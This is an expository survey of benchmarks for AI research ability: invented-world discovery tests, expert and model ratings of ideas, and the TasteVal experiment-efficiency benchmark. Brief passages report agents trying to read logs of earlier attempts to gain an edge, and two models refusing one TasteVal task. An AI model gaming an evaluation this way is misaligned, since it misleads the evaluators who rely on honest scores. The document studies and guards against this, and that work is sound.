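Designers can ensure that a model isn't recalling the answer by inventing a world and hiding its laws. Rowstron and Chadha did this for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026). They created five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five rules, all unlike those of the real world.

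An agent called Albert investigates each world with three to six simulated instruments. One part of Albert proposes several hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until Albert submits a theory or 24 hours pass. Model judges then count how many of the planted rules the theory contains, and people check many of the results.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds, which had some rules that no model found. But scores had risen sharply in the six months before the test.

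In an invented world, the laws contradict ordinary science, so remembered facts are of little help. The designers have a complete list of the true rules, so they give an agent credit for each one it finds. They can also identify its false claims, but so far they don't subtract points for them. An agent that finds three rules and invents two others gets the same score as one that finds three and invents none.

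The scores also come from the best of three attempts in each world. If a model has an even chance of finding each of five rules in any attempt, it finds 2.5 rules on average, but the best of three attempts averages 3.4. The worlds did not remove contamination entirely. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so Rowstron and Chadha now isolate each run.

An invented world removes much of the difficulty of choosing what to investigate. Its designers wrote every rule, so each one is something people could already imagine and program. The agent can rely on there being rules to find, and the few instruments it receives strongly suggest which quantities matter. A researcher who wants to know why a model fails at a new hospital has no such guidance. The cause might be something nobody has recorded, and the researcher might have to invent a way to measure it. Success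 in an invented world is good evidence that an agent can infer rules from its own experiments, but much weaker evidence that it could find a promising question in a real field.

### What a sound test would need

A sound test would collect the hypotheses before anyone knows the answers, as Li and colleagues recommend for their own forecasts. No model could then have read the results, and nobody could choose the evidence with them in mind. Scientists would also have to test hypotheses that no later paper matches, though a random sample would be enough. If a system proposed 500 hypotheses and 12 of a random 60 proved true, about 20% of the full set would be true, give or take 10 percentage points.

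Every system would need to be allowed the same number of guesses and penalized for false ones, or a system could score well by submitting a long list. Each hypothesis would have to make a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong, and the method of Xie and colleagues could help check this in advance. Human experts should work from the same evidence and under the same limits as the systems. The designers should run the test with the data removed and with the hypotheses shuffled to see how much of the score comes from guessing.

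Testing many hypotheses by experiment is practical in machine learning, where Bansal and colleagues could try 288 ideas. In a field where each experiment takes three months, a laboratory that tested 60 hypotheses one at a time would need 15 years. Even then, the results would show only which hypotheses were true, and experts would still have to judge which were worth proposing.

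## Ratings of research ideas by experts and language models

Scientists usually decide which ideas deserve an experiment by asking people who know the field, and benchmark designers can do the same. An expert can rate an idea before anyone tests it, and can give credit to a good idea that no published paper contains. But the rating is an opinion about work that nobody has done yet, and another expert may disagree.

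### The same ideas before and after the experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large comparison of ideas from experts and a language model in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. They asked only for new ways of prompting language models, because other researchers could later test such ideas cheaply.

Forty-nine researchers had ten days to write one idea each. They each received $300, and the writers of the five best-rated ideas each earned another $1,000. On the same topics, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the literature and wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic. Removing near-duplicates left only about 5% of them. The model then compared the proposals in pairs, and those that won most often went to the reviewers. A third group of 49 ideas came from the same agent, but the study's first author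 chose them by hand. Only 17 of them were among the model's choices.

Reviewers might have recognized the AI ideas by their style, so Si and colleagues gave everyone the same template and had a language model rewrite every proposal in a uniform style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI proposals from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. In 298 blind reviews, 79 researchers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to settle that.

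Zhang and colleagues point out that each person contributed one idea, while the agent's entries were selected through an extensive search. The result therefore applies to the whole process of generating and selecting ideas, and a typical idea from the model might have done much worse.

A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the ratings held up once the ideas were carried out. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to researchers who did not know whether their idea came from a human or an AI. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper, and 58 reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the results. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

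| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Si and colleagues ran a second analysis that treated each review as independent, and the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure except novelty. The first analysis is safer because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent.

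Ratings given before the experiments also predicted poorly which individual ideas would do well. Their correlation with the ratings given afterwards was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about AI ideas. Wen and colleagues similarly found that experts did no better than chance at picking which of two ideas had worked better.

A rating before execution can show that an idea looks new and practical to people in the field, but it only predicts whether the idea will work, and here the predictions were too favourable to the AI ideas. Even the novelty ratings may have depended on more than novelty. Running an experiment does not make an idea less original, yet the AI ideas' novelty ratings fell by a full point after execution. Reviewers may have noticed similarities to earlier work once they had a full paper to read, or disappointing results may have lowered their opinion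 of everything else.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. The weak correlation is more likely to hold for them because it also reflects how well people can judge untested ideas. Testing ideas is expensive, which helps explain why most studies collect only ratings. Each project cost about $2,700 in pay, at $20 an hour plus a $600 completion bonus, before computing and reviews.

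### What 6,749 scientists preferred

The largest study of this kind covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the authors of 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) to rate AI ideas about their own research. They prepared the ideas in four steps:

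1. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's central puzzle, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses.
2. A filter discarded any puzzle or background text that came too close to stating those hypotheses.
3. Language models proposed hypotheses from what was left. There were 26 in all: 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two research agents with web search.
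4. Each author received the five hypotheses that differed most from one another.

The scientists rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing they were to adopt it. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. Those who replied resembled those who did not on every recorded characteristic, though people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply.

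Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that a program can calculate how similar two texts are. They estimate that a 0.1 increase in similarity is associated with a rated probability 0.34 points higher on the nine-point scale and a rated novelty 0.32 points lower. Among ideas with the same quality ratings, willingness to adopt still rises by 0.13 points.

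Part of this preference may be justified. The authors had already tested their hypotheses and knew the results, so they had good reason to consider a similar idea probable. This explains less well why they were also more willing to adopt similar ideas, even after the analysis accounts for how probable they rated them.

Probability also mattered most when scientists decided what to adopt. Each extra point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points for adoption, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Biologists and medical scientists gave probability more weight than social scientists did, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the cost of failed experiments. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality about the same as others did. A single rating for overall promise would therefore reflect the rater's field,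 seniority and tolerance for risk as well as the idea's merit.

AI ideas in social science received the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that language models do worse in fields with competing interpretations because the models have no consensus to imitate. Social scientists may also be stricter raters. Because participants rated only AI ideas, the study cannot separate these explanations or show whether scientists would have preferred ideas from other people.

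### Reliability and the best possible score

If two experts rate the same idea differently, no judge can match them both. Inter-rater reliability therefore limits how closely even a perfect judge can match expert ratings.

To calculate the limit, suppose that every idea has a true quality *T*, and that a rater's score is *X* = *T* + *E*, where *E* is an error unrelated to the idea's quality or to other raters' errors. The reliability of a single rater, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true quality:

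ρ = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*))

This is also the correlation between two raters' scores, because the scores have only true quality in common. If ρ is 0.3 and the scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, true quality has a variance of 0.3 and the errors have a variance of 0.7.

A perfect judge reports *T* exactly. Its covariance with one rater's score is 0.3, so the correlation is:

0.3 / (√0.3 × √1) = √0.3 ≈ 0.55

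Averaging five raters reduces the variance of the error to 0.7/5, or 0.14, and leaves true quality unchanged. The average score has a variance of 0.3 + 0.14 = 0.44, so a perfect judge's correlation with it is:

0.3 / (√0.3 × √0.44) = √(0.3 / 0.44) ≈ 0.83

For *k* raters, the limit is √(*k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)). Ten raters would raise it to 0.90. A correlation of 0.5 with one expert could mean that a judge is nearly perfect, while the same correlation with a panel of ten would leave a lot of room for improvement.

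The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, but shared errors don't average out. If all reviewers are too impressed by a certain kind of proposal, the calculation treats their shared mistake as true quality. The optimistic ratings of AI ideas in the execution study may have been such a mistake, in which case adding reviewers would not have corrected it. A judge can also exceed the limit by predicting a particular rater's taste, for example by favouring ideas that resemble that rater's own work.

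A reliability of 0.3 is realistic for scientific reviews. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time. If scores follow bell curves, the expected rate of agreement is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the reliability, so 61% corresponds to a reliability of about 0.34. By the same formula, with √ρ in place of ρ, a perfect judge would agree with one reviewer about 70% of the time.

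### Language models as judges of ideas

Bao and colleagues gave three language models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which could search for earlier work, did best, but no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. If the scientists were about as consistent as conference reviewers, the highest possible correlation would be 0.58 rather than 1.0, and a second scientist's ratings would have had a correlation of only about 0.34 with the first's.

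The models did worse on a stricter test, in which the researchers took pairs of ideas about the same paper and checked whether a judge preferred the same one as the author. The o4-mini judge agreed with the author 43% of the time on novelty, 41% on feasibility and 55% on probability. The models gave most ideas similar ratings in the upper middle of the scale, and scores below 50% probably reflect ties, which cannot match an author's preference. Asking for more extreme ratings hardly helped. Simpler measures of novelty, such as counting unfamiliar word combinations, also did little better than chance.

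The two tests can disagree because a rater can improve its correlation across all ideas by noticing that one paper's ideas are generally better than another's. Comparisons within one paper require the rater to choose between ideas about the same puzzle, as a scientist with several possible projects has to do.

Training on human ratings helped considerably. Bao and colleagues started with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and trained it to give each idea a score *r*. Under the standard method for learning from comparisons, the probability that a scientist prefers idea A to idea B is:

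P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' choices more likely, and it widens the gap between two scores when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On pairs held back from training, the biology version agreed with the scientist 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability. The social science version reached 64%, 62% and 67%.

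These figures exceed the 61% agreement between conference reviewers, and 69% is very close to the 70% that a perfect judge would reach if the two settings were equally reliable. They may not be, because conference reviewers compare whole papers on different subjects, while these authors compared short ideas about their own work. The gain shows that scientists' preferences follow patterns that a model can learn, but a judge trained to reproduce ratings will also learn the raters' biases, probably including any tendency to underrate unfamiliar ideas.

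The three untrained judges date from 2025, but newer models still do worse than human researchers in at least one field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge AI safety proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores if they wished. They kept only the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence, which left 92 pairs of proposals. They estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers on these pairs 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Claude Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

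Selecting only pairs of proposals on which people agree makes the score easier to interpret, but it also changes what the benchmark measures, because it excludes proposals that divide experienced researchers. Some of those may be the unusual ideas that most need good judgement. Discussion can raise agreement because people notice mistakes, or because they defer to a persuasive colleague.

LiveIdeaBench (2024) automates the rating completely. It prompts a model to generate an idea from a single scientific keyword, and a panel of other language models rates the idea for qualities such as originality, feasibility and clarity. Automation makes it practical to repeat this for more than a thousand keywords. However, the benchmark relies on the kind of untrained model judge that agreed only weakly with scientists in the study by Bao and colleagues. A larger panel would help if the judges made different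 mistakes, but much less if they shared a preference for the same kind of idea.

In *InnoEval*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to improve the judge by giving it more evidence and several points of view. Their system breaks an idea into parts such as its motivation and method, then searches papers, websites and code for related work. Five simulated reviewers with different academic backgrounds each see only some of this material, to imitate the limits of a real reviewer's knowledge. They score the idea on clarity, novelty, feasibility, validity and significance, and another model combines their reports into a decision.

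The reference answers are two AI conferences' decisions on the papers the ideas came from. InnoEval put 73.7% of ideas in the correct one of three classes based on those decisions, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier system and 34.6% for a model that simply reasoned step by step. InnoEval also chose the better of two ideas in 80.8% of easy pairs and 63.0% of hard ones.

This is good evidence that searching for related work helps a judge predict conference decisions. It is weaker evidence about untested ideas, because the conference reviewers had read finished papers with results. An idea taken from a finished paper may also be clearer than it was at the start, since its authors have had months to correct it. Qiao and colleagues can restrict the search to material from before a given date, but that does not remove anything the model learned in training.

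A narrower approach is to judge only whether an idea is new. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that finds the ten most relevant earlier papers and compares the idea with them. It matched expert labels on 81% of 32 ideas, which is promising, but the test was very small. Another system separates an idea's problem, method and findings before looking for similar work. Its novelty scores had a correlation of 0.384 with experts' ratings of 93 ideas, compared with 0.385 for simply asking GPT-5 Mini. An elaborate method may add little, and finding out requires comparing it with a plain model.

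### Research design and the choice of question

Overall ratings can also hide the difference between choosing a good research question and knowing how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) introduces SnyderBench, a test designed to separate these two skills. It compares AI proposals with the work of Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who advised Hall and often wrote papers with him.

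Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 papers by Snyder as examples of good taste. Each model then proposed 15 studies of cause and effect in American politics, and more than 260 of the proposals were usable. Graders saw an AI proposal beside a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were language models and others were PhD candidates who knew little of Snyder's work. For each pair, they judged which design would answer its own research question more convincingly, and which study would teach us more about something important if nobody yet knew the answer.

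GPT-4 beat Snyder on design only 9% of the time. Older models often proposed comparing states with and without a policy, even though such states differ in many other ways. From January 2026, almost all new models beat Snyder's designs more than half the time. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control divide people or places into comparable groups. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives GPT-6.2 Astra a win rate of 93%.

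The models did much worse at choosing questions. According to 杨, no model released before 2026 and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better than Snyder. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best at design, did worse at choosing questions than some weaker models.

The choice of papers probably influenced both results. Snyder wrote many of them decades ago, and standards for studying cause and effect have risen since, so a current model has an advantage on design. Snyder has an advantage on question choice because his highly cited papers mostly address questions that other political scientists have already shown they care about. A fairer test of question choice would include his less successful papers or his unpublished ideas, which Hall and Myers say they would love to try. Snyder's designs, unlike the model's, had also already worked with real data. A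 natural experiment can look excellent in a proposal but fail when the researcher discovers that the records are missing or that the groups were not comparable.

The human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better, but the models' losses could still be meaningful. Suppose every grader prefers Snyder's question 60% of the time, but their choices on any particular pair are unrelated. Two graders will then agree on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected from random choices. Over several hundred comparisons, however, Snyder's lead would be clear. Such ratings could show that one source of questions is better on average without helping anyone choose between two particular questions.

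Hall and Myers also consider a more basic explanation, that the quality of a political science question may not be a meaningful concept. Experts might disagree for that reason or because a few paragraphs don't give them enough information, so low agreement alone can't show which explanation is right.

### What separate ratings miss

Even accurate ratings of individual ideas can mislead, because they do not show whether the ideas differ from one another. Suppose a laboratory can test five ideas. System A offers five versions of one idea. Each version has a 30% chance of being right, and all five are right or wrong together. System B offers five unrelated ideas, each with a 20% chance of being right. A judge who scores ideas one at a time will prefer system A, but the chance that at least one idea is right is 30% for system A and 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) for system B.

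This matters because language models repeat themselves. The agent in the 2024 study had to discard about 95% of its ideas as near-duplicates, even though its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. Reviewers could not see this repetition because they saw only the best few ideas.

Bisht and colleagues tested whether using several models would help, in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. They gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI the full text of 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model ten times per paper for new hypotheses that would extend it. They then used embeddings to calculate how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

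In materials science, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, not much below the 0.72 for repeated answers from a single model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. As a check, the models also had to work out the hypothesis behind a set of published experiments. The similarity was higher there, as expected for a task with a definite answer.

To estimate how many different hypotheses a set contains, Bisht and colleagues used the Vendi score. It starts with a table of the similarity between every pair of the *n* hypotheses, divided by *n*, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, which measure how the variety is spread across separate directions:

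Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

Ten identical hypotheses score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. If every pair has a similarity of 0.72, ten hypotheses score about 3.1. In the experiment, ten hypotheses from one model counted as 2.9 distinct ones in materials science, and taking one from each of ten models raised the score only to 3.6. In biology, the same change raised the score from 2.6 to 3.1.

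These figures are hard to judge because the experiment had no human comparison. Ten scientists who had read the same paper might also produce overlapping ideas. Hypotheses about one paper will also share much of its vocabulary, which raises their measured similarity even when they propose different mechanisms. The small gain from adding models is the more useful result, because these problems affect the results both with and without the added models.

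Bisht and colleagues suspect that one cause is training models to give answers that people prefer, since people tend to prefer what is familiar. Their experiment is consistent with this but did not compare models with and without such training. Bao and colleagues found that reasoning models produced a wider range of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, which were especially alike. They found no sign that models from the same company were more alike than others, so choosing models from several companies may add less variety than choosing reasoning models.

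A benchmark could score sets of ideas instead of single ones. Designers would have to count only the distinct ideas that pass some standard of quality, because a list of unrelated nonsense would score well on variety alone. They would therefore still need good raters.

A varied set of ideas can still lack an entire type. Bao and colleagues trained a program to recognize null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Scientists seldom proposed them, and every model proposed them even less often, probably because journals rarely publish null results and the models' training data therefore contains few examples. Raters who score only the ideas they are given will not notice that a type is missing.

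Bao and colleagues argue that the same tendency now affects published science. They searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 for null claims. The share of papers without any had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing suggests a link, but the researchers could not tell which authors had used a language model to develop or write up their ideas, and other changes in publishing may have contributed. They also built a simulation in which a field learned much less when AI suppressed null results. Because they assumed the suppression, the simulation shows how much it would harm a field but is not evidence that it is happening.

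## Measuring research judgement

An expert who rates an untested idea is guessing how it would turn out. Running the experiments a researcher chooses is a more direct way to measure their judgement, but the results also depend on how well the code is written. An agent that picks a promising experiment and ruins it with a bug will probably score lower than one that picks a dull experiment and runs it perfectly, even though the first agent had the better idea.

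Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal, their October 2026 benchmark, to measure research judgement separately from coding. They argue that earlier benchmarks either test the two together, as MLE-bench and RE-Bench do, or test judgement on papers whose results are already known.

### Splitting the work between two models

Jaffe and Sherburn divide the work between a Researcher, the model under test, and a Coder, which is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. The Researcher describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the Coder writes and runs the code and reports back. The Researcher then reads the report and chooses the next experiment. This usually continues until the run has used up its 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

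The paper gives an example from its sample task, selecting training text in nine languages. The Researcher begins by asking for a plain baseline. Each language gets an equal share of the 500 million tokens, about 55.5 million, and the Coder takes documents in their original order without filtering them. There is too little Zulu to fill its share, so the Coder repeats the Zulu text between four and five times. The report must give the error for each language. The experiment is unlikely to produce a good score, but without it the Researcher could not tell whether a later, cleverer selection had helped.

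The Coder is capable enough that it could easily contribute its own judgement, so the designers restrict it. It is not allowed to fill in important missing details, try variants nobody requested, explain results or suggest next steps. One monitoring model reads each experiment description before the Coder does, and rejects it if it is too vague or dictates the code. Another checks the Coder's reports for advice and for scores on the hidden test set. The Researcher can also ask a separate model, the Liaison, whether the Coder is making progress or is stuck.

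For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the general problem before seeing the task. The experts then directed the same Coder as the models, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline is the best expert attempt on each task. Each task had three experts on average, so a typical model run is compared with the best of about three people, who is harder to match than an average expert.

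Having one model direct the research and another write the code might have held the models back, since a researcher who writes the code sees details that a report omits. To check, the designers had Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It was about as efficient alone as when it directed a second copy of itself, with a ratio of 1.05 between the two results (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). This is reassuring, but because Opus 4.8 programs well, it doesn't show how much the split helps a model with good judgement and poor coding skills, which is the case it was designed for.

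The format may have been harder for the human experts. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per human run, compared with 0.5 per Claude Opus 5.5 run, and three-quarters of the rejections in human runs were for vague descriptions. Jaffe and Sherburn don't treat the rejections as clear evidence that the format held the experts back, because rejections used no computing time and became 69% less common between the first and last ten hours of computing. Still, the experts were learning to write for an unusual assistant while they worked on the problem.

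### Two ways to score a run

TasteVal's main score, the compute multiplier, measures how efficiently a researcher uses computing time:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours to reach a score / model's GPU hours to reach the same score

A GPU hour is one hour of work by one GPU. If the expert reached a certain score in 40 GPU hours and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Jaffe and Sherburn would say the model has twice the expert's experimental taste.

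Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the designers compare the computing time each took to reach the weaker run's final score. They count the weaker run's whole budget and the stronger run's hours up to that score. If a model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert reached after 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Each run has one chip and performs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means that the model needs half the time on the same hardware. It doesn't mean it could finish in the same time with half as many chips, because a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while extra chips only allow more experiments in each round.

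The comparison works poorly when a model is far from the expert's level. Once a model passes the expert's best score, further improvement adds nothing to its result. The designers therefore compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, Claude Opus 5.0 or the experts. They assign the experts the release date of Opus 4.8. They then convert the result to the human scale. If a new model is 1.5 times as efficient as a reference that is itself 1.3 times as efficient as the expert, its multiplier is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95.

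The second score, the performance multiplier, ignores speed and compares only the final results. It starts from each run's test score *y*, rescaled so that the weak submission gets 0 and the expert gets 1:

*s* = (*y* − *y*_weak) / (*y*_expert − *y*_weak)

They replace any negative *s* with 0 and average the runs on each task to get *v*, with a minimum of 0.01. The performance multiplier is the geometric mean over the *T* tasks:

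*m* = (*v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*_T)^(1/T)

Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of two tasks. On the first task it gets 1.2, 0.8 and −0.5, so *v*₁ is (1.2 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.67. On the second it gets 1.5 every time. Its performance multiplier is √(0.67 × 1.5), or 1.0, the same as the expert's, although its results on the two tasks were very different.

### How the models compared with experts

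| System | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
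| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, and it is the only model in this table whose whole interval lies above the experts' level. Its advantage in cost was much larger, with an average run costing $282, including the chip and all the supporting models, compared with $9,123 for an average human run. o1 had the lowest multiplier, 0.07, which means that the expert would have needed an estimated 2.8 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

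The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers on different tasks often differ by orders of magnitude. A model that was ten times as efficient as the expert on four tasks and half as efficient on the other four would have an overall multiplier of 2.2, close to that of Opus 5.5. If it were half as efficient on five tasks instead of four, its multiplier would fall to 1.5. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the tasks, but leaving that task out for every system hardly changed their results.

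Cheating seems to have had little effect. An auditor built on Opus 5.5 examined every run, and Jaffe and Sherburn checked the submissions it flagged and discarded those it had flagged correctly. It flagged no final submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest setting. However, people checked only the flagged submissions, so they would not have noticed violations that the auditor missed.

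### Why one measure accelerated

The compute multiplier of leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. Both trends come from the same runs, so estimates of how fast AI judgement is improving could differ greatly depending on which multiplier is used.

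The likely explanation is that each further improvement takes longer to find. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.7 after 8 hours and 1.0 after 40. An older model finishes at 0.7, so its performance multiplier is 0.7 and its compute multiplier is 8/40, or 0.2. A newer model reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, so its multipliers are 1.1 and 2. The performance multiplier has risen by 57%, but the compute multiplier has risen tenfold. Similarly, in the real results, the performance multiplier rose by 63% from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier rose about eightfold.

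The scoring rule may add to the difference, because the compute multiplier jumps when one run overtakes another. Suppose the model and the expert both find their best submission after 25 hours and make no progress in the remaining 15. The model's multiplier is about 25/40, or 0.63, if its score is slightly lower than the expert's, and 40/25, or 1.6, if its score is slightly higher. Averaging many runs smooths out the jump, but a model that goes from narrowly losing most comparisons to narrowly winning them will still appear to have improved greatly. Long periods without progress are common, since 57% of Fable 5.1's runs did not improve after the first 30 hours.

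Neither trend is known precisely. The performance multiplier may have accelerated too, because its most likely turning point was also in December 2025, but the evidence for a change was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). When Jaffe and Sherburn varied the method behind the 3.0-month figure, the median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months, even without the two newest models.

Opus 5.5 can match an expert's result in less than half the computing time, which would matter to a laboratory that is short of chips. A laboratory hoping for results that experts could not get would learn more from the performance multiplier, on which the best models are only 9% to 14% ahead.

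### What good experimental judgement looks like

The transcripts show differences that are not visible in the scores. In the strongest human runs, participants first measured how much results varied by chance when they repeated an experiment unchanged, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn judge that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

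Suppose that repeated runs of the same experiment vary with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher runs the old version once and a new version once, and the change actually makes no difference. The new version will still appear more than one point better 24% of the time. A researcher who tests ten useless changes and adopts any that appear more than one point better can expect to adopt two or three. On a benchmark, this mistake wastes some computing time, but in a published paper it would produce false claims.

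The experts also ran about twice as many experiments as the best models, usually with one change in each. They cancelled an average of 5.4 experiments per run, while Fable 5.1 cancelled 0.6. Fable tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea partway through, and it cancelled most often because of bugs. It still scored higher on average than the best experts. A model can evidently make up for weak habits in one part of research with strengths in another, perhaps wider knowledge of published methods, and a single multiplier cannot show which part is weak.

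Some of these habits improve when a model has more time to think. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a version that had to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle while waiting for an experiment. It began to predict numerical results in advance, list the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and search the literature more widely. It was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version and cost 53% more, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

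Predicting results is part of research judgement, because a researcher who already knows how an experiment will turn out need not run it. Designers can test this skill separately. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from the benchmark's runs and had models predict each score from the experiment's description and the earlier results. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in the run. For example, if those scores typically changed by 4 points and a prediction was off by 2, the scaled error was 0.5.

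Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because chance affects the results. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. If the trend since GPT-4 Turbo continues, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030. This improvement is much slower than the recent growth in the compute multiplier, which suggests that better forecasts of individual results are not the main reason for that growth.

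### Whether this is taste

TasteVal may not measure taste. Its designers choose the problem and the metric, and the Researcher learns from a scoring script within minutes whether a change has helped. A skilled optimizer could do well without asking whether the problem matters or the metric is right. On this view, TasteVal separates judgement from programming but still tests only how well a system raises a score.

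Jaffe and Sherburn claim to measure only the experimental part of taste. They concede that progress on the benchmark seems to have come from "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

Claude Fable 5.0 searched the literature and classified 540 final submissions from 18 models by originality. A submission was "tuned" if it followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, "composed" if it combined published components, "modified" if it changed the structure of at least one component, and "invented" if it contained a component that did not exist in the literature. None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

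Neither the models nor the experts invented a new method, so the result isn't strong evidence that models lack originality. Of the experts' submissions, 20% tuned existing methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them. With 40 hours of computing and a familiar kind of problem, a researcher with good judgement would probably combine known methods. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would have a new idea when it needed one. There were also only 24 human runs. If experts invented something in one run out of 20, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 runs.

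The designers tested more directly whether the models were only optimizing the metric by withholding the scoring rule. The two Claude models kept roughly half their efficiency, when they should have done very badly if they were only following the score. However, they still knew that a hidden score existed and had a fairly good idea of what it rewarded.

"Experimental efficiency" might be a better name for what TasteVal measures. This skill is valuable, and there is fairly good evidence that current models have it.

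### Judging work that has no score

Other tests of judgement use expert opinion instead of experimental results. One is TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn consider it close to their own benchmark because it separates judgement from coding and covers work that nobody has done yet. But its reference answers are researchers' preferences, and nobody runs the proposed studies.

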